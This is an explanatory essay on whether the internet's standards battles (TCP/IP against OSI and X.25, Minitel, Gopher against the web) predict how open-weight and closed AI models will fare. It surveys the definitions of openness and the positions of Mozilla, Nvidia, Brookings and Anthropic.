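# Open and closed AI models: what the internet's standards battles do and do not predict

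## What do open and closed mean for networks and for AI models?

The internet works because computers from different makers follow the same protocols, which are agreed rules for exchanging data. In the 1980s and 1990s, its core protocols, TCP/IP, displaced rival designs that governments, telephone companies and computer makers had backed. Many technologists and executives now treat that outcome as a precedent for AI, arguing that models anyone can download will beat, or should beat, models that a company keeps on its own servers and sells access to. Others think the precedent fits badly, and some who accept it point out that the internet's open design left security holes that engineers are still patching.

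The word "open" covers several different properties in this debate. Telling them apart takes a little vocabulary from networking and from machine learning.

### Protocols, standards and layers

A protocol specifies details such as how a message begins, how the receiver acknowledges it and what happens if part of it goes missing. A standard is a specification that many makers follow. An official body may approve it, or makers may converge on it on their own.

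Engineers stack protocols in layers, each doing one job and relying on the layer beneath. When a browser fetches a web page, Wi-Fi or a cable carries the data to the nearest router. IP moves it in packets from one network to the next. TCP, running on the computers at each end, resends whatever goes missing and puts the packets in order. HTTP, the web's protocol, carries the request for the page and the server's reply. IP treats a web page and a video call alike, so a programmer can invent a new use for the network without changing it. In *The Internet Isn’t Facebook*, Mark Nottingham (2026) calls this by its common name, "permissionless innovation". The inventors of the web, for example, did not have to ask telephone companies for approval.

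The same freedom makes the internet hard to change. Nobody has a list of everyone who uses a protocol, so, as Nottingham points out, engineers cannot set a day for all users to switch to a new version. The operator of a closed service such as Facebook can change it for everyone at once.

### Weights, training and interfaces

A language model consists of a program and a very large collection of numbers, its weights. Given some text, the program uses the weights to calculate how probable each possible next word is. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A developer might use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it to remove the refusals.

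Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another. Whoever runs the API decides what customers can build on it. For example, when OpenAI changed the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that depended on them faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

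*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. That procedure may include standing instructions from the company, filters and web search, so an outsider cannot tell which part of the system produced an answer. The paper defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input.

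The developer of a closed model can therefore change it while people are using it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. A downloaded copy stays the same, which helps scientists who want to repeat an experiment but is a problem for a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release.

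Downloadable models also differ in what comes with the weights. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four labels:

- "Weights available" means that the licence restricts how people may use the model.
- "Open weights" means that the weights and the code for running them carry an open-source licence.
- "Open source" adds the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of any data that the developer cannot share.
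- "Open source with open data" requires all of the training data.

In looser everyday usage, "open-weight" commonly covers any model whose weights people can download. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, put Meta's Llama and the Chinese model families Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in that group. He separated them from "fully open" models such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers also publish data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron falls between the two groups because Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it. Fully open models are rare among prominent releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source.

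### Three kinds of openness

A specification is open when anyone may read it and build a product that follows it. A process is open when anyone may help decide what the next version will be. An artefact, such as a program or a set of weights, is open when anyone may copy and change it.

Any of these can exist without the others. AT&T offered the Unix operating system under a proprietary licence, yet it succeeded as a collaborative project, according to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), the nearest match in the AI literature, assesses how transparent, accessible and inclusive of outside contributors each part of an AI system is. It lists eight parts, including computing hardware, data, weights and human labour, and a developer may open one while closing the rest.

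The table applies the three kinds to the main network designs and to AI models. OSI (Open Systems Interconnection) was the official international family of network standards, and Systems Network Architecture (SNA) was IBM's design for connecting its own machines. The closest thing a model has to a specification is the architecture, training code and data used to make it.

| | Open specification | Open process | Open artefact |
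|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | Yes; the documents are free | Largely; anyone may now join the working groups | Varies; free and proprietary versions both exist |
| OSI | Yes, but the documents cost money | Partly; delegates came through official bodies | Varies; mostly commercial products |
| IBM's SNA | Partly; IBM published technical manuals | No; IBM decided | No; IBM sold its own products |
| Open-weight model | Partly; architecture yes, full training recipe usually no | No; the developer decides | Yes for the weights, within the licence |
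| Fully open model | Yes; data and code are public | Seldom | Yes |
| Closed model | No; only the API has public documentation | No | No |

TCP/IP was open mainly as a specification and, increasingly, as a process. Companies could sell closed products that followed it, and many did. An open-weight model is open as an artefact, but outsiders have no say in what its developer does next. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), OpenAI eventually released the weights of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and returned to open weights in 2025 with gpt-oss. Meta moved from the open-weight Llama to Muse Spark, which it launched as a closed model and then promised to open. One exception is BLOOM, a 2022 model that Lambert describes as the product of a community-driven training run. That is about as close as a large model has come to an open process.

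Agent protocols, which AI agents use to reach tools, users or one another, are much more like TCP/IP than any set of model weights is. Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Nobel and colleagues are wary of such arrangements. They observe that in older open-source projects a community usually formed first and a foundation followed to look after its work, whereas in AI a company often designs the project and its governance before any foundation is involved. Even so, a closed model can work with an open protocol, just as Facebook runs on the open internet.

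### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, draws the comparison most directly. In the introduction to its September 2026 report, its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, recalled that one company, Microsoft, had tried to own the way into the web and that an open community had prevented it. "The same play is running again, one layer up," he wrote. According to Mozilla's *Owners, not renters*, Microsoft's Internet Explorer held 95% of the browser market before Firefox cut that to 55% within a few years. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) used a different example, in which developers chose HTML and HTTP, the web's open format and protocol, over closed services like AOL.

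Mozilla's version of the argument is partly a call for developers to build on open tools, several of which Mozilla makes or funds. Mozilla writes in its strategy post that AI could follow the path of the web "but only if someone builds it", which is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

The Brookings commentary, adapted from an address to the European Parliament, uses the history to discuss competition policy. It argues that open internet standards let today's technology giants grow and that those companies are now stopping others from rising the same way. It calls for governments to keep data, computing power and models from becoming bottlenecks. The O'Reilly essay draws on the example of Apache, the open-source web server that beat products from Netscape and Microsoft.

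Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, is the most widely signed statement. It barely mentions protocols and likens open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s. The letter appeared days after White House officials had floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, and RedMonk counted 235 signatory companies by the end of the week. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights, since more people running their own models means more demand for its chips. Two years earlier Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made the best-known argument of this kind in a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which compared Llama to Linux and closed models to the proprietary versions of Unix that Linux overtook.

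These precedents do not all support the same conclusion, because HTTP is a specification, while Firefox, Apache and Linux are programs. If open specifications win because everyone needs to connect to everyone else, we can infer little from their success about a model that can run alone on one company's servers. If open programs win because many people improve them, their relevance to AI models depends on whether many people can improve a set of weights.

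Most published criticism targets the analogy between open AI models and open-source software. Nobel and colleagues reject it for three reasons: source code was the only component that mattered in software, whereas AI has many; companies that open their models do so largely for strategic advantage; and the owners of chips, data and electricity can shut others out whatever a model's developer chooses. *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, by the insurer Armilla, makes a narrower point: "Nobody submits a patch to a weight file." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further. According to Fortune (2025), he called the debate over open source a "red herring" because language models are opaque even to those who can inspect them.

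Anthropic was also the most prominent company not to sign the July 2026 letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei opposed a ban and agreed with much of the letter, but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders over attackers. He did not discuss the internet's history in the reply.

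The protocol comparison has drawn less direct criticism. O'Reilly's essay accepts that TCP/IP and HTTP helped keep the internet open, and concludes that the protocols between components deserve more attention than the weights, which it calls "table stakes". On that view, the internet's history is a reason to care about MCP but provides little evidence about whether Llama or Claude will have more users.

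### The argument in five steps

Put together as an argument about safety, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Open systems won. TCP/IP displaced its rivals, and the web displaced closed online services.
2. They won because they were open, and not mainly because of public money, good timing or simpler engineering.
3. The victory cost security and control. The internet's design left gaps that engineers had to fill later, and it removed control points, places where a telephone company or a government could observe, block or change what others did.
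4. AI resembles the internet in the respects that made openness win and made it costly.
5. Safety plans should therefore assume that open models will prevail, and should favour measures that still work when anyone can run a capable model.

Advocates of open models mostly emphasize the first, second and fourth steps and say less about the drawbacks. The Nvidia letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, while Brookings blames the internet's harms to privacy and child safety on the closed platforms built on it. People worried about misuse have more reason to focus on the third step, and they can plan for open models to win without wanting that outcome.

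The conclusion could also be true even if the history doesn't support it. Krikorian observes that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears were never customers. A criminal needs only one sufficiently capable model to download, even if nearly every business pays for a closed one. "Prevail" might therefore mean taking most of the market, or only being available and good enough to do harm. The internet's standards battles are mostly relevant to market share. The potential for harm depends on what the best downloadable models can do, and how soon after the closed ones they can do it.

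## How did the internet's protocols beat their state-backed and proprietary rivals?

The argument's first step, that open systems won, is true of the network protocols. A government paid for the engineers' work, which people tend to forget when they tell the story as a victory of informal engineers over governments. The main technical disagreement was older than OSI, and both sides had reasonable arguments.

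### Circuits and datagrams

The telephone system used circuit switching, which reserves a path between two callers for as long as they talk. This wastes capacity when computers are connected, because they send data in bursts with long gaps in between. In the 1960s, Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation in the United States and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently developed packet switching, in which computers cut data into small blocks that share the lines with everyone else's. By the early 1970s, network engineers largely accepted packets but were arguing about how much work the network should do with them.

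Suppose a physicist in London sends a file to a computer in Geneva, and the file fills three packets.

On a network that offers virtual circuits, the London computer first places a call by sending a request with Geneva's full address. Each switch on the way chooses the next line and records the choice in a table under a short number. Once the Geneva computer accepts the call, the three packets need to carry only the short number. Each switch looks it up, checks the packet for damage and sends it along the same path. An overloaded switch can make the London computer wait before sending more. The packets reach Geneva complete and in order, and when either computer ends the call, the switches delete their entries. If a switch breaks down during the call, the call fails and the London computer has to place another.

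On a datagram network, the London computer puts Geneva's full address on all three packets and sends them without first setting up a call. Each router reads the address, picks a line that leads towards Geneva and keeps no record of the packet. Suppose the second packet reaches a router with no spare memory, which discards it, while the third takes another route and arrives. The Geneva computer detects the gap from the packets' sequence numbers and acknowledges only the first. When no acknowledgement of the second arrives, London sends that packet again, and Geneva puts the file in order. The routers play no part in the repair. If one of them breaks down, the others can send later packets around it, and the transfer continues because only the two computers at the ends keep records of it.

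The French engineer Louis Pouzin built a network called Cyclades on datagrams in the early 1970s. He had seen Davies's simulations of the idea, and he disliked having both the network and the computers check for errors. "I thought one was enough," he recalled in History of Computer Communications. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had opened its research network, the ARPANET, in 1969. That network delivered messages in order, as a virtual circuit would, but did not correct errors from end to end.

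Both methods had drawbacks. Setting up a call takes time, which matters for short messages, and the switches need more memory and more complex software. Every datagram carries a full address, and nothing in the network itself stops too many computers from sending at once. The resulting congestion nearly proved the critics of datagrams right. In 1989 Carl Sunshine, who had helped write the first specification of TCP, recalled "serious performance problems" in the mid-1980s and conceded that the critics might have been right on some points. Van Jacobson remedied the problem between 1986 and 1988 by changing TCP so that sending computers slowed down when the network was congested.

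### What the carriers wanted to sell

Sunshine thought that the American military researchers cared most about robustness and letting each network run itself, while the operators of public data networks cared most about accountability and control. Carriers also had a financial motive. *OSI*, Andrew Russell's history in IEEE Spectrum, attributes the preference for virtual circuits to the wish of IBM and the telephone monopolies to protect the income from their existing businesses. A carrier selling virtual circuits could promise reliable delivery and charge for it, whereas one selling datagrams would provide only basic transport and leave the more valuable work to its customers' computers. Pouzin accused the carriers of "forcing you to take more service than you need".

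Companies without a monopoly also had commercial reasons to prefer virtual circuits. Larry Roberts had managed the ARPANET project before leaving to found Telenet, a private packet network in the United States. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP, suggested that Telenet use it. Cerf recalled that Roberts refused because customers would buy only virtual circuits. Virtual circuits also let customers' computers run simpler software, which mattered when computers were slow and memory was expensive.

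In 1972 researchers from several countries formed the International Network Working Group, chaired by Cerf, to agree on a datagram standard. They reached a compromise in 1975 and submitted it to the CCITT, the international committee that set telephone standards. Telephone engineers dominated the committee, which rejected the proposal as too risky and untested. Pouzin complained that its members would accept packet switching "as long as it looks just like circuit switching". Between 1975 and 1978 the French government withdrew its funding from Cyclades. Cerf resigned from the group, left Stanford University and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, where the two could develop their protocols among the agency's own contractors without a committee's approval.

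In 1976 the CCITT adopted X.25, a standard based on virtual circuits. It specified how a customer's computer should communicate with the network and let each carrier design the network's internal workings. The French carrier had already tried the approach on a small network, which began with three switching computers and customer lines of 4,800 bits per second, according to *RCP, the experimental packet-switched data transmission service of the french PTT*. Carriers in Britain, France and Canada opened X.25 networks to the public, and Telenet also adopted the standard.

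Businesses that wanted to connect their computers usually bought a network from the manufacturer. IBM introduced SNA in 1974, designed around terminals that communicated with a central computer, and Digital Equipment Corporation followed in 1975 with DECnet, which linked computers as equals. By some measures, IBM's networking activities at the end of the 1970s were a hundred times the size of the ARPANET. Pouzin expected the main fight to be between IBM and the carriers, as an informed observer of the time would have.

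### OSI as the official alternative to IBM

OSI began in 1977, when representatives of the British computer industry, with American and French support, asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for "network standards needed for open working". They wanted equipment from different makers to work together, and they wanted to compete with both IBM and the carriers. Delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting, which ran from 28 February to 2 March 1978.

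The chairman was Charles Bachman, an American database expert. He proposed dividing network communication into seven layers, from the physical cable at the bottom to applications such as e-mail at the top, so that separate committees could write standards for each. Bachman drew on IBM's SNA but, unlike IBM, treated all computers as peers. That appealed to companies such as General Motors, which had dozens of plants full of machines that could not exchange data.

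Many veterans of the failed datagram proposal joined the OSI work, as did telephone engineers from the CCITT. They did not settle the old disagreement over datagrams and virtual circuits, so OSI included both as options, and two systems that chose different options could not simply connect to each other. ISO published the seven-layer model in 1984 as a plan for a set of standards. The protocols themselves had to pass a four-stage approval process before companies could build finished products around them.

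### How TCP/IP acquired its users

TCP/IP started with a much smaller problem. *Inter Networking* (2019) describes its origin as "an obscure research project" that Kahn ran as a middle-ranking manager at ARPA. Kahn was working on two packet networks, one using radio and the other satellites, and wanted computers to communicate across both. The design that he and Cerf published in 1974 drew on Pouzin's datagrams. A network could join without rebuilding its internals because the new protocol required very little of it beyond trying to deliver packets. In July 1977 the researchers sent data across the ARPANET, the radio network and the satellite network together. The following year they split the original protocol into TCP and IP, so that applications that needed speed more than perfect delivery could do without TCP.

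The Defense Department made TCP/IP its standard in 1982, and on 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's previous protocol. In *OSI stack*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, Noel Chiappa recalls that ARPA told its grant recipients to convert or leave the network. These recipients included all the top computer science departments in the United States. Nottingham's observation that engineers cannot set a date for the whole internet to change did not yet apply, because ARPA set the date and also funded the users.

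ARPA and another military body, the Defense Communications Agency, had meanwhile paid researchers to write TCP/IP software for popular operating systems, including the version of Unix developed at the University of California, Berkeley, which many universities ran. From 1983, companies sold Unix workstations that came with TCP/IP and a connection for Ethernet, the local network technology, so departments that bought them for other reasons also got the internet's protocols.

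Civilian agencies then enlarged the network. In the early 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding supercomputer centres at universities, and in 1986 it connected them through NSFNET, which ran TCP/IP and gave other research institutions access to the machines. A committee of federal agencies also steered NASA and the Department of Energy towards TCP/IP, according to Chiappa, who believes that this early body of users eventually drove the alternatives out of business.

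### Governments order OSI

While some American agencies were building TCP/IP networks, others were planning to replace them. In 1985 the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, recommended that the Defense Department move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy computers that followed OSI, starting in August 1990. This policy was called GOSIP, for Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile. Britain had its own GOSIP, which applied to any company selling systems to the government, and the trade ministry set up groups to help manufacturers comply.

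The decision seemed sensible to many people outside the research world. The managers of the internet's publicly funded backbone did not admit commercial traffic until 1992. OSI was "the only game in town", as IEEE Spectrum put it, for a business that wanted to link different makes of computer.

European governments and the European Community also used research grants to promote OSI. Brian Carpenter, who then worked on networks at the physics laboratory CERN, remembers the carriers lobbying in Brussels so effectively that a proposal containing the words "datagram" or "TCP/IP" had little chance of a grant. Helsingius (2026) replied to Carpenter in *History from 1960s to 2025 (ARPANET to TCP)* that this was why EUnet, a European network of Unix users, produced a plan for moving to OSI "that we had to have, but knew we would never use".

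In 1989, several well-informed people still expected OSI to win. Bob Metcalfe, co-inventor of Ethernet, complained that the improvement over TCP had not been worth a ten-year wait, but concluded that "OSI is now inevitable". Sunshine predicted that OSI's architecture and protocols "will dominate in the future". Even Cerf said in 1990 that OSI "eventually will get there".

Others remember the matter as already settled. In *Why did TCP win?*, a 2025 discussion among internet veterans, Crocker (2025) said that the war was over by 1989. He recalled a speaker at a conference in about 1990 who admitted that OSI had always been two years from readiness, said that it had now made real progress, and estimated that it would be ready in 1992. In the same discussion, Partridge (2025) recalled that Cerf used to say he had realised at a 1989 trade show that TCP/IP was pulling ahead. That is hard to reconcile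 with what Cerf said in 1990, and statements from the time are better evidence of what people expected than memories from 35 years later. Cerf may also have thought that TCP/IP was winning for now but would eventually lose, which was a common view.

In May 1989 Carpenter gave a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" to RARE, Europe's association of research networks. He writes in *First Eurociscos* that his own answer was mixed but that the audience's reaction was "conclusively 'Yes'". They gave him the only standing ovation he ever received at a technical conference. In January 1990 he and two colleagues advised RARE to recognise TCP/IP as a complement to OSI, and as "preferable to proprietary protocols for immediate use". The following month RARE accepted TCP/IP as suitable for scientific work but said its OSI policy remained in place.

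CERN had made the same adjustment. Carpenter, quoted in Crépin-Leblond (2021), recalls that its official policy in the mid-1980s was to replace a jumble of protocols with OSI, but that it changed course when its suppliers turned out to support TCP/IP much more widely. CERN opened its first outside connections over IP in 1989. It also contributed to the internet's success through the web, which was invented there, but the protocols were gaining ground before the public had heard of the web.

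### What British universities did when they had a choice

Britain offers an unusually clear test because its universities had a working national network with an official protocol, and an official plan to replace that protocol with OSI. The network, JANET, opened in 1984. It used X.25 with a set of British standards on top, called the Coloured Books, which were meant to be temporary. *From Diversity to Convergence* (Rutter, 2005), a doctoral thesis on British computer networks, reports that a committee published a detailed plan for the move to OSI in 1987 and that JANET's funders set aside £2 million for it.

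Computer scientists already had TCP/IP with Unix, and they kept asking the Joint Network Team, which planned the network's development, to offer it instead. The team declined because it considered OSI the better design, did not have the resources for two changes of protocol, and, as a body that spent public money, was supposed to follow GOSIP.

The pressure grew as other researchers found things they could not do. Physicists at Glasgow needed the same protocols as their collaborators at CERN and at DESY, a laboratory in Hamburg. The gateway that translated British e-mail into the internet's format could not keep up with the traffic. Scientists also wanted X Windows, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used TCP/IP and displayed the results of a program running on a distant computer. The Joint Network Team looked into adapting X Windows to OSI, but manufacturers were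 not interested in a product for such a small market.

Official plans had little influence on what people used locally at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, a large research centre near Oxford. Paul Bryant, its head of communications, reported in January 1991 that DECnet carried 75% of the laboratory's traffic, IP 20% and everything else 5%. Most of the DECnet traffic came from Digital's VAX computers exchanging data over Ethernet. These figures cover only one laboratory and reflect the machines it had bought, but they show that a proprietary protocol could still carry far more traffic than TCP/IP two years after the supposed end of the war.

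In March 1991 the Joint Network Team started a trial of TCP/IP on JANET. The funding body approved the trial but, partly because it was committed to OSI, gave it no money, so the team called it Shoestring. People at about fifteen institutions donated time and equipment. Within eight months IP traffic on JANET had overtaken X.25 traffic, and in November the trial became an official service. Rutter puts IP traffic at 26 gigabytes in August 1991 and 96 gigabytes in January 1992. The service grew from about 5,800 computers shortly after its launch to more than 16,800 within five months, and 80% of universities switched from X.25 to TCP/IP within six months.

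Official policy took longer to change. In an e-mail of 29 November 1991, reproduced in the University of Cambridge's *Progress* (2014), Tony Stoneley of the university's computing service warned astronomers that it was still "absolutely forbidden" to send internet-style mail into the new service. He expected some relaxation of this national ban, but thought that Britain and the rest of the world would probably move to X.400, OSI's e-mail standard, at some point too distant to plan for. The astronomers could by then fetch files directly from the United States, which Stoneley considered perhaps the most valuable result of the whole exercise.

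By 1992, 90% of JANET's traffic was internet-related. Mike Wells, the first director of networking, told the funders that "we can't any longer insist that people have to use X.25", because the requirement was stopping them from working. The funders agreed and made TCP/IP the network's official protocol.

### How a rival became a component

Shoestring could start without money because it left JANET's X.25 switches in place. When a computer at one university sent an IP packet to a computer at another, a router at the edge of the first campus opened a virtual circuit across JANET to a router at the second. The first router put the IP packet inside X.25 packets, as ordinary data, and sent it through. The second router took it out and passed it to the local network. All of JANET was a single link in the IP route between the two computers.

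ARPA had used the same technique years earlier, and it changed the purpose of X.25. The carriers had designed X.25 as a complete service in which the network guaranteed delivery, but TCP did its own checking at the ends and gained little from the guarantee. The historian Janet Abbate has pointed out that OSI's layers made X.25's lesser role easier to accept, because engineers who were used to placing protocols in a stack could regard it as a layer beneath TCP/IP rather than a competitor.

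The usual alternative was a gateway that translated messages from one protocol family into another. Bryant called gateways a well-known cause of "loss of quality and frustration", and Stoneley's e-mail gives an example. Digital's machines sent mail with quotation marks in the reply address. This was legal, but most Unix systems removed the marks, so replies failed. Cambridge could repair its own computers but not the half a million or so others with the same fault. Wrapping a packet and unwrapping it later avoids this kind of trouble because nothing along the way has to interpret the contents.

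The technique spread across Europe on networks intended for OSI. IXI, a European backbone based on X.25, opened in 1990 as part of a project to promote OSI. At the end of 1991, two Brussels universities attached a router to send IP through their IXI connection, and their traffic rose thirtyfold. Eric (1992), who reported this on a mailing list for European internet operators, wondered "how much traffic on IXI is *not* IP". When the engineer Dai Davies brought IP to IXI's successor, EuropaNet, also planned as an X.25 network, purists on both sides objected. In the Internet Hall of Fame's *Protocol Wars* (2015), Davies describes a seminar in Japan where a man at the back made obscene gestures throughout the talk because Davies was recommending a mixture of protocols.

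Other protocols could run over TCP/IP, just as it could run over them. The Dutch academic network ran OSI's X.400 mail over TCP/IP while it waited for the remaining OSI standards. In 1994 JANET began wrapping X.25 packets inside TCP/IP for sites that had not yet converted, the reverse of Shoestring, which had carried IP over X.25 three years before. Which protocol ended up carrying the other depended on where the users and their applications were. With most of them on TCP/IP, it made little sense to keep paying for X.25 underneath, so the Joint Network Team moved IP onto its own circuits. JANET closed its X.25 service in August 1997.

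### The revolt of 1992

OSI had one more chance to succeed, as part of the internet. The internet was growing so fast that its designers foresaw a shortage of addresses and trouble with routing, which they had not anticipated in the 1970s. In 1992 several leaders of the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the development of the protocols, recommended considering a replacement for IP based on OSI's Connectionless Network Protocol (CLNP).

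CLNP was a datagram protocol, so adopting it would not have meant accepting the carriers' view of networks. NSFNET's backbone had already been carrying it alongside IP since August 1990. Even so, the hundreds of engineers who met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 1992 were outraged, and by IEEE Spectrum's account they "sacked their leaders for their heresy". At the same meeting David Clark, one of the internet's architects, gave the engineers their motto, "rough consensus and running code". Cerf took off a three-piece suit to reveal a T-shirt reading "IP on Everything".

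IEEE Spectrum treats the revolt as evidence of prejudice, and the similarity of the two protocols supports that reading. But the engineers also had a practical reason to worry about who would control future changes if the internet depended on an ISO standard. They designed their own successor to IPv4, called IPv6, and defined it in 1996. By 2013 it carried about 1% of internet traffic.

Governments gave up on OSI soon afterwards, though its seven-layer model survived in textbooks. In 1994 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed that GOSIP allow TCP/IP and stop requiring OSI, and the change became part of federal purchasing standards the following year. The Corporation for Open Systems, which companies and the US government had set up to promote OSI, shifted to products that supported several protocols.

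### One state's project against others

Funding for TCP/IP was overwhelmingly public and mostly American. ARPA paid for the design, much of the early software and the network researchers used for testing. NSF paid for the backbone that took it to universities across the country. Some of the military money went abroad, including to Peter Kirstein's group at University College London, which helped to test TCP from 1975. *ARPANET Project Annual Report* (Kirstein, 1978), addressed to Cerf at ARPA, acknowledges support from the US Office of Naval Research on its title page. The protocols drew on French ideas and British experiments, but the American government directed the programme.

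OSI's supporters could therefore say, with some justification, that they were defending an international standard against one country's military project. They could also call OSI open, since no company owned it and any manufacturer could build products to it. OSI's procedures gave every interested party a right to take part, which Russell considers its fatal flaw. Cerf and Kahn had given up on that kind of process in 1975.

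The US government was itself divided, so describing the contest as America against Europe oversimplifies it. The Commerce Department was requiring OSI while NSF was extending a TCP/IP network, and the Defense Department was planning to abandon the protocols it had paid for. Both sides also used their budgets to discourage the other. Brussels discouraged TCP/IP proposals, while Cerf, by one account, refused to let ARPA's contractors use their funding to attend ISO meetings.

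The two kinds of state support worked differently, though. Those who mandated OSI were telling buyers to wait for products that manufacturers had mostly not finished. ARPA had working software before it made anyone switch, and it compelled only researchers at a few hundred sites who depended on its funding.

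## How did the web displace closed online services, and what closed again later?

By 1990 TCP/IP connected several hundred thousand computers, but it was of little use to anyone outside research. People who wanted to read the news, book a train or talk to strangers on a screen used a service that one organisation controlled. In France, about one home in six already had the equipment to use such a service. The web drew users away from these services during the 1990s, and companies then built new closed services on top of it.

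### Minitel

In the late 1970s France had one of the worst telephone systems in the industrialised world, and its leaders worried about American dominance in computing. A 1978 report to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed tackling both problems by combining telephones with computers. The national telephone administration, later renamed France Télécom, opened the resulting service to the public in the early 1980s. People called it Minitel, after its terminal, a small screen with a keyboard.

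According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, a user of the service dialled a local gateway by telephone and typed a short code, such as 3615 SNCF for the railway. The gateway then connected the user to the railway's own computer over Transpac, a public X.25 network. France Télécom ran only the network, whereas the British Post Office hosted everything on its rival service, Prestel. Companies could put a Minitel service on any machine if its output followed guidelines that France Télécom published free of charge.

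Firms had little reason to build services for Minitel without users, so the French state gave away 5 million terminals between 1983 and 1991, according to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998). To give people a reason to use them, it also put the telephone directory online. The directory had 24 million entries and remained the most popular service. A billing system called Kiosque added per-minute charges to the telephone bill. France Télécom kept about a third and passed the rest to the service provider, so a small firm could earn money without handling payments. The bill did not show which services a customer had used, which helps to explain why sex chat lines took up nearly half of consumers' time on the system in 1987.

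Minitel use peaked in 1993 at 89.7 million hours, not counting the directory, on about 6.5 million terminals. The often-quoted figure of nine million includes personal computers, according to History of Information's *The Minitel*. In 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something through Minitel, while 800,000 in the much larger United States bought something over the internet.

Minitel's decline was slow at first. By 1997 usage had slipped to 83 million hours, but there were more calls than in 1993. Minitel had a large installed base, and the head of the French service companies' trade association said most of them wanted to keep it because its payment system sheltered them from competition on the internet.

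The OECD blamed Minitel's technical stagnation on a proprietary standard, although a table in the same report lists the system as "non-proprietary", and the published guidelines support that label. A better explanation is that France Télécom controlled the network. Only it could make upgrades, and it had millions of terminals to replace. These still showed text in black and white and could not save a page. The state had to approve every server. At first only newspaper publishers could use the billing system, so entrepreneurs printed sham newspapers to qualify. Charging by the minute also meant slow services earned more than quick ones.

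In 1997 France's prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel could hinder newer technology. Only 14.3% of French homes had a personal computer in 1995, compared with 32% in Denmark. But Italy, which had no network on Minitel's scale, was at 14.0%, so Minitel may not have caused France's low figure.

Minitel's annual revenue had fallen from about a billion euros to 30 million by 2010, and 85% of that 30 million went to the service providers, according to Trecolle and Murutampunzi's *France pulls plug on Internet forerunner Minitel* (2012). The X.25 network that Minitel ran on was also closing. In reply to *Minitel*, a written question from Meunier in the National Assembly, the government called the network obsolete and said that France Télécom had delayed the shutdown by nine months so that providers could adapt. Minitel closed on 30 June 2012, fifteen years after JANET had stopped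 using X.25.

### Gopher's fee and CERN's release

Minitel and the web differed in so many ways that we can learn little about openness from the outcome. Gopher is a closer comparison. Like the web, it ran on TCP/IP and came from a publicly funded institution, the University of Minnesota, whose programmers released it in 1991. A Gopher user picked an item from a menu and received a document or another menu, possibly from a computer on another continent, whereas the web put links inside documents. Lee argues in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* that the early, text-only web was not obviously better. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, proposed a hybrid of the two in March 1992, but Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, declined after looking at the web, according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016).

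In early 1993 the University of Minnesota, which was cutting budgets, announced that companies would have to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars to use Gopher. Many users had contributed code and felt betrayed. On 30 April CERN took the opposite course with its web software, declaring that it "relinquishes all intellectual property rights to this code". About a year later, the web overtook Gopher.

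This is the closest the internet's history comes to a natural experiment on openness, and several participants thought the result was clear. Levine wrote in *gopher broke* (2022) that Gopher "committed suicide". According to VDict's summary (2001) of *Weaving the Web*, Berners-Lee similarly thought the university's legal missteps did more harm than the protocol's limitations. A former IBM employee recalls in Meshed Insights' *WWW* (2013) that his project chose a web page partly because running a Gopher server might have required a licence.

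The numbers from 1993 are less clear, but the fee did not drive away Gopher's existing users, at least not quickly. The University of Minnesota's campus newsletter, *CISN May 1993* (1993), counted more than 1,250 Gopher servers soon after the fee became known. In June, Berners-Lee's *Latest NSFnet trends* (1993) put the number of registered web servers at around 75. By April 1994 there were 6,958 known Gopher servers, over five times as many as a year earlier. Sanders's *WWW packet count info and history* (1994) plotted traffic on the American backbone from January 1993 to September 1994 and found that Gopher's grew in a fairly straight line while the web's seemed to grow exponentially.

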